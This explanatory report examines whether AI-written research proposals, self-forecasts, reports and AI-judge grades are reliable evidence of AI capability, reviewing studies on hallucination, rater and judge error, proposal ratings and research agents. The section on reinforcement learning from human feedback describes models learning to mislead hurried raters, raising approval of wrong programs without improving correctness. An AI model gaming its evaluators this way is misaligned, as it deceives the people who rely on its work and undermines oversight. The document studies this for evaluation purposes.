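# Can AI-written research proposals and self-assessments be trusted as evidence of what AI systems can do?

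## What kinds of claims do AI systems make about themselves?

A research proposal sets out, before work begins, what someone should investigate or build and how. AI systems now write such proposals, predict whether they will succeed at a task, report on work they have done and grade one another's reports. Some of these texts are self-referential assessments, in which a system judges its own abilities or work, or those of another system built on the same model. People may read any of these texts as evidence of what AI systems can do, but some are much stronger evidence than others.

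AI systems can contribute to research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites FunSearch, which produced advances in mathematics by running every program its language model wrote through an automatic evaluator. The evaluator determined which programs worked, so nobody had to rely on the model's account of them. Many AI-written texts reach their readers without such a check.

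### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It predicts the next token from the text so far, adds it, and repeats the process with the longer text (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). In pre-training, the stage that takes most of the computation, developers run the network over a huge text collection and adjust its numbers to reduce its prediction errors.

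Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. If a model cannot separate true statements from plausible false ones, it will sometimes write the false ones, at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate in telling them apart. Birthdays are a clear case, because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting a model to the statistics of language, not to producing one word at a time, which human speakers also do.

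Developers then refine the model in post-training, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two main forms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that people prefer. Usually a second network, the reward model, learns to predict people's rankings and then supplies the scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the reward can come from checking whether the output is correct. A research proposal has no result to check when it is written, so its reward has to come from a person's or another model's rating of how good it looks.

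Training on human ratings improves models. Türkoğlu describes an experiment in which raters preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of a model more than a hundred times larger. When the two worked from a supplied text, the small model added unsupported information in 21% of cases and the large one in 41%. But such training can also raise approval without raising correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. For programs, the reward depended on the two simplest tests, because people who check code in a hurry tend to write simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points,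 but correctness barely changed. People accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6% before the training, and some wrong programs passed every test the raters had written. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Those models were tiny by present standards and the raters had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The effect can occur whenever raters cannot check everything they approve, even if they don't enjoy flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyzes three collections of human ratings and finds the preferred answers only modestly more agreeable than the rejected ones. In one collection, raters often marked answers down for agreeing.

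Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A developer who tunes a model to such tests will tend to get confident answers, quite possibly including confident answers to questions about the model itself.

### Agents and AI judges

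A language model alone only returns text. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code runner, a file system and web search. When the model outputs a command, surrounding software called scaffolding runs it and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Ding and colleagues count a system as an autonomous research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and selects the next action in that stage without a person choosing for it. The agent's final report is still generated text, but unlike a bare model's answer, it comes with files, logs and program outputs that a reader can compare with it.

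An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of a person or of another AI system. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic case as

ŷ = J(x, C)

where the judge J receives an item x and a context C, such as a list of criteria, and returns a verdict ŷ. In pairwise grading the verdict names the better of two items, and in pointwise grading it is a mark for a single item. The judge has nothing to go on beyond x, C and whatever its training left in the model. If x is a report on an experiment, then the agent's working files and the outcome of running its code again lie outside the judge's reach, and a report that looks complete may contradict them. Some newer judges are themselves agents, able to open files or repeat a step before they return a verdict.

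### Proposal, forecast, report and grade

Suppose an AI system works on memory for language models. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a memory design is a component that would store material from earlier text and retrieve it when a later question requires it. AI systems can produce four kinds of text about this project, and each can be false while the others are true.

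A proposal is a claim that a design should work. The claim would be false if competent engineers built the design as described, tested it fairly and found no improvement, but a botched attempt would not refute it. Raters usually assess a proposal's novelty, feasibility and value before the proposed experiments have produced results (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*).

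A forecast is a system's claim about its own ability, such as "I can build this design." It would be false if the system tried and failed within a stated budget of time and computing power. Without a stated budget, hardly any outcome could refute it, because a longer attempt might always succeed. If a forecast gives a probability, such as 70%, one failure does not refute it. Only a series of forecasts can show whether events predicted at 70% happen about 70% of the time, a property called calibration. A system may be unable to build an excellent design, and being easy to build does not make a design useful.

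A report is a claim such as "I built it and error fell by 30%", meaning, for example, that wrong answers on a test fell from 20 in 100 to 14 in 100. The report is false if the run never took place or if the files hold different numbers. It can also mislead when the numbers are accurate, because the system was compared with a poor one (a weak baseline) or because the result was picked afterwards from many attempts. Ding and colleagues list both among the ways a finished manuscript can fail to amount to a discovery. "I built it" can mean that a program runs or that it does what the task requires. Zhang and colleagues describe a benchmark of 102 scientific programming tasks on which, counting the best of three attempts, a Claude model's programs ran without failing in 92.2% of cases but did what the task required in only 32.4%. Readers need records to check such claims, and developers often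 withhold them. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or step-by-step traces needed to reproduce a run.

A good grade means that the report is sound. The grade would be wrong if the report had a defect that undermined its conclusion, even if the 30% figure happened to be right. A careful report of a failed design deserves a good grade, so a good grade doesn't mean the design is good.

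The forecast is always a self-assessment. The report is one wherever it contains judgements of the system's own work, and the grade is one if the judge runs on the same model as the author. The proposal describes the memory design and contains no statement about its author, so a reader who takes it as a sign of ability is inferring from the quality of the text that the system could carry out what it describes.

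### How much a text shows

That inference has a standard measure. A text is evidence of an ability to the extent that the text is more probable if the system has the ability than if it lacks it. The quotient of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(text, if the ability is present) / P(text, if the ability is absent)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for using a likelihood ratio: the odds before seeing the evidence, multiplied by the ratio, equal the odds afterwards. Odds are a probability divided by the probability of the opposite, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Even an impressive text leaves the odds unchanged if its likelihood ratio is 1.

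In an example with invented numbers, an observer starts with a 20% probability that a system can carry out the memory project. A system that can carry it out writes a good proposal with probability 0.9, and one that can't still does so with probability 0.7, because it has learned from many papers on the subject, including how they argue. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, so reading a good proposal raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.32, and the probability from 20% to about 24%.

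Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such systems, 200 can do the project, and 180 of those write good proposals. Of the 800 that cannot, 560 also write good proposals. So only 180 of the 740 good proposals, or about 24%, come from systems that can do the project.

Now suppose the system builds the design, which then undergoes a hidden test that the system could not see or alter while it worked. If a capable system passes with probability 0.8 and an incapable one with probability 0.05, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 16. A pass therefore raises the odds that the system is capable from 0.25 to 4, and the probability from 20% to 80%. The increase is large mainly because an incapable system rarely passes. If the test leaked and an incapable system passed half the time, the same result would raise the probability from 20% to only about 29%.

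A bad proposal is stronger evidence than a good one. In the invented example, a capable system has a 10% chance of writing a bad proposal and an incapable one has a 30% chance, so seeing a bad proposal lowers the observer's estimate that the system is capable from 20% to about 8%. Proposals can therefore help to show that a system is incapable, even where a good one is only weak evidence of capability.

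The ratio also depends on the ability in question. A competent proposal is almost conclusive evidence that the system can write one, but weak evidence that it can build a memory design that works.

### Fluent text and shared faults

AI systems may be nearly as likely to write fluent text about a task when they lack the ability to do it as when they have it. Zhang and colleagues rank claims about automated research on a five-level scale, with surface plausibility (how a piece of work reads and looks) at the bottom and scientific contribution at the top. One benchmark they review asks for a hypothesis that a set of data supports. An older model, Llama-3, scored 11.5 without seeing the data and 12.1 in a set-up that wrote code to analyse it. Both scores are low, but the model achieved nearly all of the higher one with only the question and a description of the data. Better training can make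 this problem worse. If incapable systems learn to write proposals as good as those of capable ones, the 0.7 in the example rises to 0.9, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and a good proposal no longer distinguishes the two.

Another person or AI system can check a report, but the checker may share the faults of what it checks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a report has an even chance of being sound, and that an AI judge approves sound reports with probability 0.8 and unsound ones with probability 0.2. One approval raises the chance that the report is sound to 80%. Approval from a second judge whose mistakes are independent of the first's raises it to 94%. If the second judge always makes the same mistakes as the first, its approval leaves the chance at 80%.

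Models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. A model that relies on its own answers to grade another model will mark these shared errors as correct. In the study, model judges also overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company as the judge.

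Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the loss. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they carry about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges would. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 come to about 3.5. Three more accurate judges, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the three amounted to about 1.4. The figure measures independent information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. Changing the company that supplies the judge is evidently not enough to make its errors independent. A system that vouches for its own report is in a weaker position still, since the fault that produced a mistake may also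 keep the system from detecting it, and the support then runs in a circle.

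## What do ratings of AI-written proposals measure?

Human experts are the obvious alternative if AI judges share the faults of the systems they grade. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, the first large comparison of research proposals by experts and by an AI system. The AI system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed, but later work on rating proposals still builds on this study.

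### The 2024 study

Forty-nine of the researchers each wrote one proposal on one of seven topics, such as coding, safety or factual accuracy. All the proposals were about prompting, which means getting better results from a language model by changing its instructions. The AI system supplied a proposal on the same topic for each human one. A third set of 49 also came from the system, but Si picked these by hand instead of relying on the system's own ranking.

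Every proposal followed one template, with a problem, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them all in the same style, and Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the AI ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. Seventy-nine reviewers, who did not know where a proposal came from, wrote 298 reviews with scores from 1 to 10.

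| Average score | Human | AI | AI, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI's lead in novelty held up in all three statistical analyses that Si and colleagues tried. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were small enough that they could be due to chance.

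The model's proposals and the experts' were chosen differently. For each topic, the model generated 4,000 short ideas, about 200 of them distinct, and a ranking step picked the top 4 to 11. Each expert submitted one idea after an average of 5.5 hours' work. Thirty-seven of the 49 experts came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared the model's top-ranked ideas with experts' middling ones. This is a fair test of the whole procedure, since a machine can easily generate thousands of ideas, but it does not show that the model's typical idea was more novel than an expert's.

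### What a rater can see

A reader can check whether a proposal is clear and its steps fit together. With more work, the reader can also look for earlier papers that did the same thing. In 80 of the 298 reviews, reviewers linked to existing papers to explain a doubt about novelty. But a score for expected effectiveness is a forecast, and a score for feasibility is partly a forecast.

Reviewers did catch some problems from the text alone. One AI proposal called for retraining a model with 176 billion adjustable numbers, which few research groups could afford. Another assumed that a model can mostly detect when it is making things up. Vague proposals were harder to judge because a step they left out may be easy or impossible. One reviewer declined to answer a question about a proposal because the proposal was too general.

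The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them in half and measured how often the two halves agreed on which proposals belonged in the top and bottom quarters. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers on language models at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, agreed 71.9% of the time. Finished papers contain results, which give reviewers more to agree on.

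Overall scores mostly followed novelty and excitement. The overall score had a correlation of 0.725 with novelty but only 0.097 with feasibility, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relation. A high overall rating in this study was therefore a sign that reviewers found the idea fresh, but almost no sign that they thought someone could carry it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), experts carried out both AI and human ideas, and the human ideas did better on many measures.

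### Novelty ratings and measured performance

*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) directly compared novelty ratings with results. AI agents worked on seven problems from machine-learning competitions, such as predicting rainfall from satellite data, and a hidden test measured how much each agent's program improved on a simple starting solution. OpenAI's o1 model then read the programs, explained the idea behind each one and rated its innovativeness from 1 to 5. These ratings had a correlation of −0.06 with performance on the hidden test, so they were practically useless for predicting which programs did well.

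That figure supports only limited conclusions, because the judge was an AI model, o1, and it rated explanations of finished code, not proposals. Zhang and colleagues, whose survey of evaluation methods covers the experiment, add that performance does not measure novelty. An original method can fail, so o1 may have judged novelty quite well.

The agents were also poor at turning ideas into programs. Even the best one closed only 9.3% of the gap between the starting solution and the best human entry. An agent built on GPT-4o closed 5.4% of the gap with its own ideas, but only 3.5% when given ideas from leading papers and top competitors. If good ideas did not help, the test scores probably depended heavily on the agents' engineering, and no rating of ideas could have predicted them well. Agents have improved a lot since then, and the correlation might be different among attempts that mostly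 succeed.

### Comparing ideas with later papers

Instead of asking raters, a researcher can wait and see what the field does. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, simulated the wait by restricting an AI system to literature from before June 2023 and comparing its ideas with 27,589 papers published between then and December 2025. A program turned each idea and each paper into a list of numbers that represents its content, and counted the two as a match if the lists were similar enough. Each idea *i* then received the score of its best match:

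score(i) = max over matching papers p of [0.6 × c(p) + 0.4 × v(p)]

Here c(p) is the paper's citation count, rescaled from 0 to 1, and v(p) is 1 if the paper appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea with no match scores 0. An idea whose best match appeared at a leading conference and had a rescaled citation count of 0.1 scores 0.06 + 0.4, or 0.46.

Jiang used the same model, Llama 3.3, to produce two sets of 100 ideas, one with access to earlier papers and one from only a topic. With access to papers, 81% of the ideas matched at least one later paper and the average score was 0.297, compared with 42% and 0.119 without it. An AI judge from a different company gave the two sets nearly the same overall marks, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, and rated the ideas produced without papers as more novel, at 7.11 against 6.68.

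Among the ideas produced with papers, those the judge rated as more novel tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. The judge gave 8 out of 10 to a proposal for a game-theoretic framework to align groups of AI systems, but the proposal was too broad to match any particular paper. It gave a below-median 7.33 to a more technical idea about making image generators run more efficiently, which matched a paper with 53 citations.

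Part of the negative correlation comes from the method. An original idea will resemble few later papers, so it can get a high novelty rating and a low score against those papers even if the judge is right. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, make the broader objection that scoring against a later paper rewards a model for recovering the one path that research happened to take. Llama's training data also ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so the model could have seen some of the papers it was meant to anticipate. But this leak affected both sets of ideas, so it is unlikely to explain why the judge failed to tell them apart.

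An idea that matches no later paper might be bad, or it might be good and overlooked. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tried to find out which is more common. They had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature up to the end of 2025 and compared them with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers' ideas at only about 18% of the level at which the papers matched one another's. Eleven reviewers then assessed 192 documents, half proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. The gap in expected success was 15 points for proposals that matched a human paper and 26 for those that didn't, so the reviewers seemed to see the unmatched ideas as weaker rather than as good ideas that had been overlooked.

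Unlike the 2024 reviewers, these reviewers could usually recognize AI work. They labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, but also 39% of the human papers, and suspecting AI authorship may have led them to lower some scores. The human papers also had an advantage because they came from projects that had already gone well enough to publish. Most of the models were small or cheap, and results varied by model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings, which suggests that similarity to later papers is a poor measure of quality.

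### The kinds of ideas that models produce

Reviewers who score proposals one at a time cannot see whether a system keeps proposing the same kind of idea. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked at whole collections of ideas. They took 11,683 papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, extracted the main idea of each, and identified four to eight earlier works that probably led to it. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and proposed their own ideas. An AI model labelled every idea by the gap it aimed to fill and the kind of contribution it would make.

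The models' ideas focused on connecting existing work far more often than human ideas did. The need to link separate bodies of work motivated 12.1% of the human ideas, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of ideas from the nine models. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. People more often proposed replacing a faulty part of an existing method, which they did in 9.13% of their ideas, compared with 0.92% of ideas from the two models that Chen and colleagues examined in detail. Letting models reason at length before answering made the pattern stronger.

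The task may have encouraged the models to link papers, because it gave them a handful of abstracts and asked for gaps across them. The human researchers had failed experiments, colleagues and years of other reading to draw on. The preference for linking remained when Chen and colleagues reworded the request or replaced the abstracts with full-text summaries. The ideas weren't necessarily bad. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were slightly more specific than the human papers about the problem to be solved, but they still clustered in the same few types. A reviewer who reads one proposal to unify two methods may find it fresh, but would probably notice a formula after reading ten.

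### Overlap with existing papers

A high novelty score can also mean that the reviewer did not know the earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 AI-generated research documents and asked them to look for existing work that each one resembled. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step for step or borrowed significantly from earlier work. These documents did not credit their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors were inadequate at catching the copying because the wording was new.

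The 24% figure shows how much an ordinary review can miss, but it doesn't show that models copy more than people do, because nobody ran the same search on human proposals. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) suggests that more elaborate systems avoid the problem, because experts gave proposals from two of them an average novelty score of 4.17 out of 5. But nobody searched the proposals for overlap, so the scores can't settle whether they contain copied material. The study was also small, with six experts and five proposals, one from each system.

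Using a language model for the search introduces a different error. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models on 40 open questions taken from newly accepted papers. When asked for a direct judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied, but it said this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The models also tended to overstate what related papers had established. A researcher who relies on such an answer may therefore drop a good idea because it sounds partly done already.

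### Predicting which idea will work

The text of a proposal may still be informative about results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could read two ideas and predict which would perform better. They took pairs of methods that a published paper had compared, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and removed the results from the descriptions. The winner was the method that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the model's training data.

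The trained system, which could also search earlier papers, chose the winner 77% of the time. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. These models may still have had some ability to pick the winner, although Wen, Si and colleagues describe their results as no better than guessing. They asked each question twice with the order of the ideas reversed, and counted an answer as wrong if it changed, so a model that guessed independently each time would score 25%.

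Human experts did worse than the trained system. On 45 pairs from language research, the majority vote of five specialists was right on 22 (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Combining the answers of the best specialist on each topic gave 60%, two pairs fewer than the system. Each specialist agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. That is not far above the roughly 69% expected if all five voted at random, since each person's vote counts toward the majority.

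Surface features had some influence on the system's predictions but cannot explain most of its accuracy. Papers usually report that their own new method wins, so the system could have done well by picking the newer idea, but its accuracy hardly changed when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make the system pick them. Wen, Si and colleagues also checked 289 other features, such as how specialised an idea was. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% of the time when it pointed to the loser.

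The most demanding test used unpublished ideas from the 2024 proposal study, about half of them written by the AI system. Researchers had since carried out these ideas, and the predictor had to predict whether each one beat its baseline. It was right on 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) later reported a similar result with a much smaller model. The study used 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark results. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. Versions trained to explain their choice reached 71.35%.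 The main test was easier than predicting the future because the training and test ideas came from the same leaderboards and years, but the method also worked on a separate set of newer leaderboards from other fields.

Both studies trained a model specifically on past winners and losers. A general model that writes a proposal has had no such training, and its writing is not evidence that it can predict outcomes. General models still have trouble judging proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. A commenter on LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave people only about ten minutes per proposal and the model little chance to think or search. The test also measures agreement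 with experts' preferences, which can differ from outcomes. The specialists who tried to predict winners did about as well as a coin toss.

### Why a good proposal used to mean more

Funders have long treated a good proposal as a sign that its author can do the work. For a person, writing one takes time and knowledge of the field, which people usually gain by doing research. Someone without that knowledge would struggle to choose suitable data or anticipate how an experiment might fail. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because a capable sender can produce it more easily than an incapable one.

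Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all applicants can carry out a project. If 60% of the capable applicants and 10% of the others write good proposals, a good proposal raises the probability that its author is capable from 50% to about 86%. If everyone has a language model, and 90% of capable applicants and 75% of the others then write good proposals, a good proposal raises that probability only to about 55%. Making proposals easier to write also changes who applies. If three times as many incapable people apply, with these same rates, the probability after reading a good proposal is about 29%.

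Funders are already having to deal with the volume of applications. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, announced a limit of six applications a year for each lead researcher, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. It also said that it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI. A cap reduces the number of applications but does not make each one more informative, and a ban is hard to enforce when experts cannot reliably recognise AI text whose style has been changed. A ban may also deter capable researchers who would use a model mainly to improve their English. Funders can instead give more weight to evidence that a language model does not make easy to produce, such as an interview about the plan or results from a small pilot experiment.

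## What happens when the proposals are carried out?

Si and colleagues called their 2024 ratings preliminary and announced a second phase, in which researchers would carry out some of the proposals. They then gave 43 researchers one proposal each and three months to complete the project. Other experts reviewed the results.

### The execution study

Human experts wrote 19 of the proposals, and the AI system, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the other 24. Each participant named preferred topics and received a random proposal from within them, so nobody could pick the most promising one. Participants could change the details of an experiment but had to keep the proposed method. Si and colleagues stopped one further project because its proposal was so vague that the participant had to make up the method.

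The participants worked for 103 hours on average, and each handed in code and a paper of at least four pages. Fifty-eight reviewers, who did not know whether a person or a model had come up with the idea, wrote 181 reviews. They rated the two groups almost equally for keeping to the original proposal and for code quality, so careless work on the AI ideas probably doesn't explain the results. However, participants spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas.

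| Average score (1 to 10) | Human, as proposals | Human, carried out | AI, as proposals | AI, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four after researchers carried them out. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. Both groups had an average overall score below 4, so neither produced many strong papers.

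### Why the fall does not prove that the human ideas were better

The scores after execution do not clearly show that the human ideas were better. The difference in effectiveness was 0.66 points, which could easily be due to chance because there were only 43 ideas and they varied a lot in quality. The same is true of the differences on the other three measures.

The differences in excitement, effectiveness and overall score do become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point. But the four or so reviewers of a project all read the same paper about the same experiments, so a single AI idea that happened to fail badly would produce several low scores. Si and colleagues describe their evidence as mixed and say the study was too small to confirm the difference they had predicted.

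The significant result concerns the change in scores, which depends on where each group started. On effectiveness, the AI ideas fell by 1.83 points more than the human ones, and this figure is the sum of two parts:

1.83 = 1.17 (the AI lead as proposals) + 0.66 (the AI deficit after execution)

Nearly two thirds of the difference comes from the high ratings reviewers gave the AI proposals. The difference is good evidence that reviewers overrated them compared with the human proposals, but much weaker evidence about which ideas were better.

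Luck probably contributed to the AI proposals' high initial scores. Across all the proposals in the 2024 study, the AI ones led the human ones by less than half a point on expected effectiveness. Among those that researchers happened to carry out, the lead was 1.17 points. Scores that are high partly by luck tend to drop when measured again, even if nothing has changed. Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the AI proposals would still have fallen by about 1.4 points, and the human ones by about 0.35, if they had started from the full study's averages.

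The ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would turn out best. On most measures, scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated. The AI proposals that reviewers found most exciting tended to become the less exciting projects.

### What the first reviewers had missed

Many of the first reviewers had assumed that the experiments would work. One wrote that an AI proposal on social bias would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, nearly every reviewer took them into account. For example, an AI idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks was little better than a basic instruction to show empathy. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

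The participants made about three changes to each idea, such as using a newer model or a more suitable set of test questions. In six AI ideas, but no human ones, they replaced the planned evaluations by people, often experts or native speakers, with automatic scoring to save time and money. One proposal about adapting answers to different cultures had received high excitement scores, and a major reason was its planned study with native speakers. A reviewer of the finished project later criticised it because no person had checked the outputs.

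This could make the comparison unfair to those six ideas, because the researchers had removed one of their strengths. Si and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without them, and the AI scores still fell significantly more than the human scores. The six ideas also show how a proposal can earn a high rating by promising work its budget does not allow. The human experts, given the same instruction to propose something feasible within three months, were better at keeping their plans affordable.

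All the ideas were about prompting, and newer models may write proposals that do better when carried out. The rule against changing the method also made the study unlike ordinary research, in which people revise an idea as results come in. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) traced how the ideas behind eight projects developed, and in each case a specific result or paper led to the decisive change. Such improvements are hard to recognise from the text alone. In 10 of 26 pairs, a judge that read only the final description preferred an untested rewrite to the version the researchers had carried out.

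### Giving agents the question

An AI system that can run its own experiments can also revise its ideas. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* using what they call shadow evaluations. An agent receives the main research question of an unpublished paper, works on it without seeing the paper, and writes its own paper. The original authors then grade the result as they would a conference submission. Because the original paper is unpublished, the agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

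The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can take on and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that have shifted away from what it was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, separate computing credits, and web access.

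Both research teams found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had asked 12 collaborators for predictions beforehand, including whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Of the 11 who answered that question, nine wrongly expected this to happen.

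The authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper received a 2 and the paper on shifted data a 1. The graders criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing, but found a few minor results interesting. One was that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it behave badly more generally.

### Where the agents went wrong

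Both agents gave up on good ideas too early. They tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped the ones that failed, though such tests could not disprove them. They had started with their most ambitious ideas, so they were left with their weakest. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts do not show that every attempt must fail.

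Neither agent started again, although both had plenty of time and money left. They could check their budgets at any time but spent less than half of their model credits. One declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Stopping then might be reasonable for a person, who could make only a few revisions in the time left, but an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents don't take this into account because they learned from human writing.

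The agents also lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so they would have been rejected without review. One agent never used the credit it had received for the best reviewing tool.

Each agent could send its paper to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished document. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders, including the hand-picked data. But it listed the serious faults among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

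Kirgis and colleagues point out that these negative reviews cannot establish that AI systems recognise poor research even when they cannot produce good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. The AI reviewer was also too generous, mostly choosing "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright.

### How much two cases can show

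Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on shifted data with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, to check whether the model or the surrounding software had caused the earlier problems. This agent found a real set of shifted data, which was an improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly. The result was again a negative finding from experiments that were too small. After some early trials, Kirgis and colleagues also asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the software. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, much as the research agents had done.

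The study has several weaknesses. It covers only two questions. The graders were coauthors of the study and knew that an AI system had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Outsiders can inspect the agent's paper and logs for only one of the two questions, because the original paper on the other is not yet public.

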